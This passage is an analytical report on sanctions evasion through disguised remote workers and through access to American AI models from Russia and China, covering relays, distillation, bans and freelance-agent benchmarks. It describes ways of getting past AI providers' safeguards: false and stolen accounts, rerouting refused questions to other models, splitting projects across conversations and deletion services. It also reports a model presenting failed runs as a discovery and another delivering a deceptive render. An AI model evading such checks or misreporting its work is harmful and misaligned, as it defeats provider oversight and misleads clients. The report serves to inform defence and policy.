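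The company put Vong on a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract involving software that monitored aircraft in flight. Its users included the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Secret Service. *Criminal Complaint Charges Two Men With Conspiracy To Commit Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, 2024), an earlier announcement, describes how people in China logged in to a secure government website, did the programming and attended the company's regular online meetings. The FAA had also approved Vong for a card that gave access to government buildings and systems.

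The arrangement lasted from March to July 2023 and earned a little over $28,000. It ended when the company applied for a secret clearance for Vong and learned from the government check that he might have another job. The company discovered the false identity only when its chief executive showed Vong's picture to the developer who had done the first interview.

Vong had worked for at least 13 companies between 2021 and 2024, which paid more than $970,000 in total. Several had placed him on government contracts. Fang (2025), in *Maryland Man Sentenced for Scheme Allowing Foreign Access to US Gov't Systems*, reports that four agencies were involved and quotes prosecutors' estimate that Vong passed on 70 to 80 percent of the money. By that estimate he kept 20 to 30 percent, while Christina Chapman charged about 1 percent for hosting laptops and handling pay. Someone willing to show an employer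 a real passport can apparently charge much more.

*Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, 2025) reports that the judge sentenced Vong to 15 months in prison, although prosecutors had asked for 30. He had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The government says his partners reached sensitive systems from China, but it hasn't alleged that they copied anything or said whether the FAA software was export-controlled. If it was, even fixing its bugs from Shenyang involved an export.

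### A borrowed clearance and an unnamed agency

A security clearance is even more useful to a disguised worker than a passport. John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defence contractor in Virginia, let others apply for jobs with his identity and his top secret clearance. Kapko (2026) reports in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* that they sent at least 88 applications between June and October 2025 and received nine offers, with salaries of $120,000 to $190,000. They received about one offer for every ten applications, while the team that Nisos watched received one for every 2,200.

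But the longest and best-paid job lasted only about three weeks and brought in $4,800. Another job was on a generative AI project for part of the US military. During a video call to check the new employee's right to work, the company saw that the person on screen didn't look like Kurrle or match his age of about 60. It dismissed the worker after 32 hours of onboarding, before any work on the military contract had begun. Kurrle pleaded guilty in October 2026 but says he didn't know the scheme was connected to North Korea.

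A worker has also got into an unnamed federal agency. On 28 July 2026, Todd Hemmen, a senior FBI cyber official, told a conference in Washington that the bureau had found the week before that a North Korean IT worker was employed in the federal government. Hemmen said investigators were still trying to understand the case and didn't describe the person's duties, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Alger (2026) writes in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that the agency hired the worker. Federal News Network, which broke the story, thought the worker more likely had a contractor's job, because direct employees go through extensive background checks.

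Nobody has said publicly whether the worker took data or money, according to *ФБР стверджує, що північнокорейський віддалений ІТ-співробітник працював на урядове агентство США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

### Wages, theft or espionage?

Much of the access that North Korean workers get comes with the job. Fortune (2025) reports that an American election campaign hired a web developer through Upwork in 2024 for a website with a $2,000 budget. The developer passed minor edits to a subcontractor, and a known North Korean IT worker logged in to make them. The campaign had interviewed the developer by phone and noticed nothing wrong, but it never spoke to the subcontractor. There is no sign that the worker wanted anything except the fee.

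Some workers do steal from their employers. The Justice Department alleges that Kim Kwang Jin got a job at a blockchain company in Atlanta in about December 2020, and that Jong Pong Ju joined a Serbian cryptocurrency firm in May 2021. It says both waited until their employers trusted them with company funds. In early 2022, it alleges, Jong took about $175,000, and Kim took about $740,000 by changing the code that controlled the money. Both were still at large when the charges became public, so no court had tested the evidence.

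Other workers steal data and demand money for it. The security company Secureworks investigated a contractor who downloaded a large amount of sensitive data during a short time in the job. The employer dismissed the contractor for poor performance and then received an extortion demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Company Accidentally Hires North Korean For Remote Work*. The download came before the dismissal, so the contractor may have planned the extortion from the start or copied the data as insurance. The FBI added in its October 2026 notice that workers had demanded payment with threats of physical violence.

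The best evidence for directed espionage is the theft from the California contractor. The Wang group looked for jobs at defence contractors with security clearances and made up work histories to suit them. Three of its workers joined the same contractor in about six weeks, and somebody took files with military labels. No ransom demand appears in the court documents.

But greed could explain most of this. Lan Duc N.'s job paid roughly $140,000 a year, and a group that knows how one company hires has good reason to apply there again. The thief may also have kept the files for an extortion attempt that never happened.

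Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security company DTEX, said in *US nationals sentenced for aiding North Korea's tech worker scheme* (CyberScoop, 2026) that North Korea sometimes gives its workers intelligence tasks, including stealing intellectual property. He gave no example, and DTEX sells protection against insider threats. An order to take particular files, or proof that a weapons designer received them, would be much stronger evidence, but neither is public. Espionage in the California case is therefore a reasonable suspicion but not an established fact.

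Researchers can also learn what workers want by giving them access and watching what they do. Researchers from BCA LTD, NorthScan and ANY.RUN spent months posing as a cryptocurrency start-up and hired suspected North Korean operatives. The results were published in August 2026, and Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* describes them as one of the most detailed public records of how such workers behave on an employer's systems. Decoys can show whether a worker looks for money, passwords or documents. But a fake cryptocurrency company will mostly attract people interested in cryptocurrency, so it is a poor test of what workers do at a defence contractor.

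### What AI could add once a worker is inside

Neither the two Massachusetts charging documents nor the prosecutors' announcements about Vong mention AI use by the workers. The effect of AI on theft by disguised workers must therefore be inferred.

The thief in California probably didn't need AI to choose files, because labels make controlled documents easy to find. AI would help more with unlabelled material, or material whose value is hard for an outsider to see. A web developer may not know which part of a radar program took years to get right, or which test report describes a weakness in a missile. An AI model can read thousands of pages, explain them in Korean and suggest which ones deserve attention. A worker who ended up at a defence company by luck could then be nearly as useful as a specialist.

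AI could also make short jobs more dangerous by helping false workers understand a company's code sooner. A new programmer can easily need weeks to learn a large code base. Honest programmers already use AI models to shorten this, and the North Koreans in Anthropic's sample asked Claude to explain code they didn't understand. The California contractor employed its first false worker for about three months. Kurrle's partners kept their longest job for only three weeks, but even that may now be long enough to find whatever is worth stealing.

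A thief can copy files without understanding them, though. The contractor in the Secureworks case quickly took a large amount of data, which a team could sort through later. AI may help most with this sorting. A few people with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, could search years of stolen data without any AI company noticing. They could also search files that workers copied before such models existed, so data that seemed useless to North Korea in 2022 may be valuable now.

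Employers may also be supplying the AI. Many companies give their programmers an assistant that can search internal code and documents, and a disguised worker would receive it along with the laptop. It is normal for a new employee to ask it how a product works. No public case shows a North Korean worker using an employer's assistant to find secrets, but an assistant with access to all of a company's files could give a junior web developer far more information than the job requires.

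## American AI models used under false accounts from Russia and China

People in a country under sanctions or export controls can have an American AI model do skilled work for them without leaving the country. They need a false account, but unlike disguised workers at foreign companies, they don't need a false career, an interview or a company laptop. In September 2026 Anthropic described people in Russia and China who used Claude this way, although the company doesn't offer it in either country. Anthropic is the only source for most of the details, and it has a commercial interest in some of them.

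### A purchasing office in Moscow

One user was a procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow who bought goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager tried to buy several items through companies in China, including German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand spacecraft-grade solar-cell wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrews.

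Claude looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and drafted enquiries in English, Chinese and Russian. The enquiries described the buyer as working in foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation and did not mention the likely end users. The manager claimed the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work, but was franker with the bureau's director. Briefings written with Claude's help cited the European trade controls, acknowledged that they blocked direct supply, and proposed shipping through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

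Much of the rest was office work. The manager used Claude with browser agents (AI models that operate websites) to collect prices and links for roughly 40 items per tender, merge spreadsheets and keep the purchasing records up to date. Claude also drafted Russian tender documents and calculated what each intermediary would add to the price. Anthropic says the system completely automated a workflow that would otherwise require a lot of manual work from a procurement clerk.

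That may be true of the paperwork, but here, as in the North Korean schemes, AI could not replace the helpers abroad. A distributor still had to agree to sell the magnetometers, and somebody outside Russia had to receive them and send them on. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the European goods arrived, though the manager did ask Claude to help change the recipient on an order described as already shipped.

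### One weapons account and eight ordinary ones

The Russian freelancers who used Claude to program attack drones did the technical work themselves. They wanted the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained an image-recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage, tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic thinks they were a small team with ties to a regional university. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this.

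The team opened its nine accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. It started on the drones in mid-May, so it had probably been using Claude for paid programming for months by then, despite the block on Russia. Anthropic doesn't say who the clients were. If some were foreign, the team was using Claude to earn foreign currency, as North Korean IT workers do. If they were all Russian, the team was using it to supply Russian businesses with software sooner or for less money than they could otherwise have got it.

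One team that was noticed because of a weapons project can't show how common ordinary use is in Russia. But Anthropic found a similar mixture when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it counted were ordinary civilian science.

### How relay services work

The Russian users hid their location by connecting through servers in other countries. Many Chinese users instead go through a relay service, a business that resells access to an AI model through accounts that hide the real user. The relay passes each customer's request to Claude through one of these accounts and returns the answer. Relays open accounts in bulk under false identities, often paying with fake or stolen cards. Some use access keys stolen from legitimate companies.

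A relay does roughly the same job as a facilitator in the North Korean schemes. Some relay traffic also passes through household internet connections, as the North Korean workers' traffic did at Christina Chapman's house. But a relay can share its accounts among many customers and replace an account in minutes, while a laptop farm needs a host for every few dozen machines.

The relays' customers vary widely. A Chinese studio used relays to run more than 20 dating apps, in which Claude played thousands of invented people. Another relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

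Some relays also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training material. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such conversations, and that its competitor MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. The MiniMax relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

People can also use Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. One of DeepSeek's customers was an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with the Russian defence ministry. The regional block failed even though the operator did not try to get round it. Anthropic also received working passwords for a Russian government database, which gives similar customers a reason to avoid services that relay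 requests.

### Distillation and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges

The Chinese AI companies wanted Claude's answers mainly for distillation, the training of one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves its answers. The developer then adjusts a weaker model, called the student, until it answers the same questions similarly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, describes this as a cheap way to transfer skills with little loss of performance. Companies legitimately distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

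Records of a model's reasoning are especially valuable for training another model, which can learn the steps as well as the result. According to Anthropic, people working for Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the records to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. They also had Claude help with research on model design and build environments for training AI.

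The next table gives Anthropic's counts for the five companies where it published one. An exchange is a request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 | 5,380 in one relay network |
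| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's total is twelve times DeepSeek's, mostly because it covers a longer period. DeepSeek's daily average was more than half of Alibaba's.

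Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, the letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, at least 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than 2 million a day. Either Alibaba's use more than tripled after Anthropic found it, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic. Both explanations suggest that the early bans had little effect.

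A later ban is also less effective against distillation, because the AI company keeps the student model it has already trained. The procurement manager in Moscow, by contrast, loses Claude's help when the account closes.

### Are the accusations true?

Alibaba did not respond to journalists' questions about the letter, according to Quartz (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory accusing Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of distilling American models. None of the six answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

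China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory by calling the accusations groundless and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral and common practice that American companies use too. After Anthropic published its own report two days later, the Foreign Ministry accused the company of distorting the facts and smearing China, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

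The Commerce Ministry had used both arguments before, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with comments from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Neither argument is an answer to the allegations about false accounts and stolen cards.

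Chinese critics also question Anthropic's motives. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian isn't a neutral observer either, and Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. But Anthropic does gain if Washington restricts its Chinese competitors. Fortune (2026) adds that being copied could even be proof of Claude's value.

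The advisory supports Anthropic's account and extends it to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It may not be fully independent, since the agencies could have got some of their evidence from the same companies. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them.

The best outside evidence comes from Reuters, which spoke to people familiar with the Chinese companies' plans. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) carries the Reuters report that Z.ai's next large model was late, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another part of the same investigation, which reported that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and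 Anthropic shut it out. The sources are anonymous, but better safeguards against distillation would not delay a company that wasn't distilling American models.

Chinese companies therefore probably did distill Claude on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much they gained. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures don't measure its role in China's wider AI industry. The number of exchanges shows how much a company took, but the same number could produce a large or small improvement. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no results that outsiders could check.

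### Export law or company policy?

Most of the bans enforced Anthropic's own rules. Its regional policy excludes users in China, Russia and other countries, and its usage policy forbids weapons development. The Edge Singapore describes keeping Claude out of China as Anthropic's decision. Another American AI company could have chosen differently, since export law in mid-2026 didn't generally forbid answering a question from someone in Shanghai, though it could forbid giving an answer that contained controlled technology or providing a service to a blacklisted military user.

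American politicians have tried to close this gap. The Biden administration wrote rules to keep China from using advanced computing through the cloud and from obtaining model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration withdrew these rules days before they were due to take effect. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to technology used through the cloud, but it was still a bill in June, according to Fortune. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power abroad, but it doesn't cover access to an American company's model.

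The United States also had not put the accused companies under export restrictions for distillation. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a blacklist for American exports, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The government did list an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore in November, but for suspected diversion of AI chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

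The Moscow case involved trade law because the manager's briefings described a way around European controls. Anthropic doesn't say which goods those controls covered. The German magnetometers are the most likely. The wafers and oxygen systems came from Chinese suppliers, so buying them may not have broken any European rule. For the drone team, Anthropic cites only its own policies. If the Russian defence ministry did pay for the work, American sanctions might also apply, even if Anthropic didn't know who it was serving.

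Stealing a credit card or an access key is a crime no matter what the thief does with Claude. If prosecutors could reach a relay's operators, they could therefore charge them with fraud without first deciding whether distillation is illegal.

### How quickly banned users return

AI companies look for suspicious accounts before they know who is behind them. In *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, Edwards (2026) reports that the agencies advise companies to watch for unusual accounts, very large numbers of requests and use that doesn't fit the customer's subscription. Anthropic uses similar signals to find accounts that belong to a relay, then tries to link them to one organisation so that it can ban them together.

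Some users are easier to detect by volume than others. At its peak, Alibaba averaged about 850 exchanges per account per day. An honest programmer running AI agents could reach that number, but thousands of new accounts doing so would stand out. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through its network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. If the accounts did nothing else, each one would have looked like it belonged to a light user.

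Organised users can return soon after a ban. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The investigation led to a relay platform that served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, and its partners helped take down the networks behind them. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models.

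When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The advisory describes operators who automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked the one they were using.

Anthropic doesn't report whether the procurement manager or the drone team came back. The group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets had already built simulation tools that run without Claude by the time Anthropic banned it, and others could continue with an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic therefore overstates the effect of its bans when it says that banning every account it could link to a weapons developer shut down the whole operation.

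In April the White House had promised to help American companies fight distillation. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the traffic that summer suggests Lawfare was right. Z.ai had planned to release its model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new limits on computing power could push the release into 2027. It released a smaller model in the meantime. The delay suggests that American companies' technical safeguards, unlike the White House plan, later had some effect.

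Safeguards in Claude itself, rather than bans, may be what slowed Z.ai. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full record, which makes copied answers less useful for training. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. It gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which it thought had weaker protection. Such measures make each exchange less useful for copying, and they still work when a banned user returns under another name.

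The agencies suggested going further and subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web objected that a company acting on suspicion would sometimes do this to ordinary customers, who could not tell that their answers were worse.

### Requests that look ordinary

A company can train a filter to recognise a question about making a virus more infectious, but the procurement manager asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each of which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". Honest purchasing staff ask for the same things, so a filter that blocked these requests would also block theirs. Even a Chinese intermediary for German instruments may be a normal distributor.

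The manager's purpose became clear from the requests as a whole, especially the briefings about evading European controls, which a more careful user would not have put through Claude. A Chinese user who worked on an anti-torpedo system falsely claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence industry. Other users split a project across many conversations so that none of them reveals its aim.

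Finding such users requires a person or another AI model to examine an account's history, which is impossible if nobody keeps it. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider deletes conversations immediately, usually to protect confidential data. The life-science relay used a service with immediate deletion to hide what its customers were asking.

The drone team used its eight other accounts for ordinary freelance programming, which was a problem only because of where the programmers were. A filter that checks the content of requests can't help much with that.

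### What an identity check adds

Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Users who show no such signs may never have to prove their identity.

The check could make relays much more expensive to run. A relay now needs somebody's documents and perhaps their face, rather than just an invented name and a throwaway email address. Ukrainian brokers charged $120 to $160 for each verified account on other sites. At that price, replacing a pool of 5,000 accounts would cost $600,000 to $800,000 every time Anthropic banned it. Alibaba could afford this, though finding that many willing people or stolen identities might be harder than paying for them. A small relay might have to raise its prices or close.

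The check is much less effective against someone like the procurement manager, who needs only one account and could buy it for about the price of a good restaurant meal. A single user making ordinary requests is also the hardest to find by other means.

Some methods avoid the identity check. A thief who uses a legitimate company's access key appears to be that company, which may have verified its identity long ago. A shell company can also have genuine papers, as did the New Jersey shell companies that hired out North Korean programmers.

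Identity checks also establish only who opened the account. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong showed an employer a real American passport, then let someone in China do the work. Americans who pass Anthropic's check and rent out their accounts would be doing much the same thing, though they would not have to attend meetings.

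## Whether AI agents can do freelance work without a person

Every disguised worker in the cases so far was a person, even when AI wrote much of the code. If an AI agent could take a paid job from the client's brief to the finished files, a sanctioned state could run many more false identities than it has programmers. The most direct test of whether agents can do such jobs is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects. It was released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers. Agents completed almost none of the projects at first. By July 2026, the best one completed about one in six.

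### Real projects at real prices

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork and bought examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of the written brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The professionals also reported how long the work took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were about 29 hours and $630.

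An agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work without help. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In the first tests, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent. Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects cost, so its successes were mostly on cheaper jobs. The judges marked 46 percent of the agents' deliverables as poor quality and 36 percent as incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client wanted. They found corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent.

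The judges agreed 94 percent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Judges who rejected every project without looking would agree even more often. The scores also don't show how an ordinary freelancer would do, because the professional's own work counts as a success by definition and nobody gave the same briefs to a second professional. A disguised worker would surely fail some of these projects too, so the gap between agents and the people they might replace is smaller than the scores suggest.

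### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

Newer models do much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the results to July 2026 and gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

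Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center didn't measure how much these changes helped, but a team of disguised workers could make most of them too.

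An agent that accepts any job could also easily lose money. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average client paid. The true figure was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit. Someone choosing only suitable jobs would also do better than an agent that had to attempt all 240.

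A dishonest contractor might not need to meet the judges' standard. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The judges opened both files, but a busy client might look only at the picture and pay. The deception would work until someone tried to use the 3D model, so a freelancer who depends on reviews can't do it often.

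### Why long software tasks are not the same as paid work

On other tests, agents seem much closer to replacing people. The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a predicted 50 percent chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work in human hours, and the model may finish much sooner.

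The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The research group Epoch AI has also tested models on work its own employees do. The table compares the latest results.

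| Test | Kind of work | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software tasks | A correct answer half the time | Tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Freelance projects in 23 fields | As good as a professional's work | 15.8% of projects |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Research, writing, design and data work at Epoch | Good enough for an Epoch employee | 82% of the standard on average, but no task fully met it |

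How long a task takes a person is a good guide to its difficulty for AI agents in software, but a poor one across freelance work in general. More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took a professional less than 27 hours, so the best models should complete most of them if METR's time horizons applied. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on longer projects than on shorter ones. Agents can finish some coding in a few minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

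One reason is how developers train the models. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so developers can have a model attempt millions of programming problems and reward the correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, probably for this reason. A computer has no similar way to check whether a client will like a logo. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful.

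*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. Astra then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. The code worked, but the conclusion was wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart too cluttered to use. Both models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

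The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found the same for six models, including the two newest. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a paid contractor, a standard closer to what a freelance client expects. The tests also somewhat understate AI's ability, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do and that Epoch now partly automates.

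A 50 percent success rate is also far too low for most paid work. A contractor whose software works only half the time will soon lose clients, unless someone checks the work before delivery. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared estimates of how long a task models can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates derived from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as the one Google reported. The METR-based estimates are extrapolations, which may explain part of the difference, but real work inside the two companies is clearly messier than a benchmark.

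METR's exact numbers are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), calculated that a consistent error in the times humans take to do the tasks could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with longer tasks. The recent growth in horizons is therefore a bigger achievement than the same growth was when models could do only short tasks.

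### Websites are easier than most freelance work

Disguised workers mostly look for the work that agents do best. The North Koreans in Anthropic's sample used Claude mostly for frontend development, and the team that Nisos watched mainly pursued jobs in software or data. Mazeika and colleagues found that even agents in 2025 could make simple interactive charts for the web. The 15.8 percent score averages such work with jewellery design, floor plans and cartoons, so it probably underestimates how well agents would do a typical disguised job.

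It is hard to say how much too low the index's figure is. The index leaves out back-end programming, which the judges could not easily evaluate. The agents also struggled with web development in the first tests, because they often could not see that a page or game looked wrong. The newer agents can click through a program and look at the screen, which should help.

The index also excludes work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. Salaried programmers regularly do both. Colleagues review their code, requirements change midweek, and they have to explain in meetings why a feature is late. For this reason, Brand and Burnham warned in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. An agent is therefore much closer to completing a small website for a freelance client than to holding a job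 at a large company.

### How a sanctioned state could use agents

In the simplest arrangement, a person holds the job, talks to the client and decides what to send, while an AI model writes code and messages. There is good evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft that North Korean workers do this. The Russian team that programmed attack drones also used Claude for ordinary freelance work, though nobody has said whether it hid its location from clients. The Chinese cases involved people using Claude through relays, but not disguised employment. The Iranians who sat interviews for North Koreans solved the coding problems themselves, so their case isn't evidence of this arrangement either.

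Better models make this arrangement more productive even if the person learns nothing new. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the result the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight. The trial was small and covered one task with an easily measured goal, so a worker with a vague client would probably gain less.

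In a more ambitious arrangement, one person supervises agents in several jobs at once. The agents do nearly all the programming, while the supervisor attends meetings, checks the work and handles complaints. Many honest programmers were already working in a similar way by early 2026, running agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The tests above suggest this division of labour is sensible, because it leaves judgment and conversation to the person.

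North Korean teams are well placed to use AI agents for freelance work, since some members already hold several jobs at once or pay subcontractors to do the programming. An agent would cost much less than a subcontractor and wouldn't contact the employer to demand back pay, which one developer in India did. But no public case shows a North Korean using agents to do freelance jobs. The rocket developers in Yemen ran several copies of Claude together, which shows that people in a sanctioned territory can manage multiple agents, but they used them for their own weapons work rather than for freelancing.

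There is no public evidence that North Korea, Russia, Iran or China has an AI agent doing a disguised job without a person. As of March 2026, Microsoft had seen no large-scale use of agents by malicious groups. The lack of a known case is not strong evidence that none exists, since a client would see only a contractor who avoids calls, and an agent built on an open-weight model would leave no record with an AI company. A stronger reason to doubt that agents hold such jobs alone is that they still fail too often.

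A North Korean worker with the usual quota of $10,000 a month would need about 16 accepted projects to meet it, at the average price in the Remote Labor Index. An agent with Fable 5's success rate would have to win about 100 projects a month to get 16 accepted, and would leave 84 dissatisfied clients. Few freelance accounts would last long with that record. An agent that took only small programming jobs could succeed far more often, but it would compete with thousands of honest freelancers who can use the same models.

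### Why would a client pay a contractor for an agent's work?

Clients can use the same models. If an agent becomes able to build a website without a person, a small business owner can give it the brief directly instead of hiring a contractor. A team that secretly uses agents can profit only from clients who don't know how to use them, don't have time, or want somebody to take responsibility for the result. There are many such clients today, but there will be fewer as agents become easier to use.

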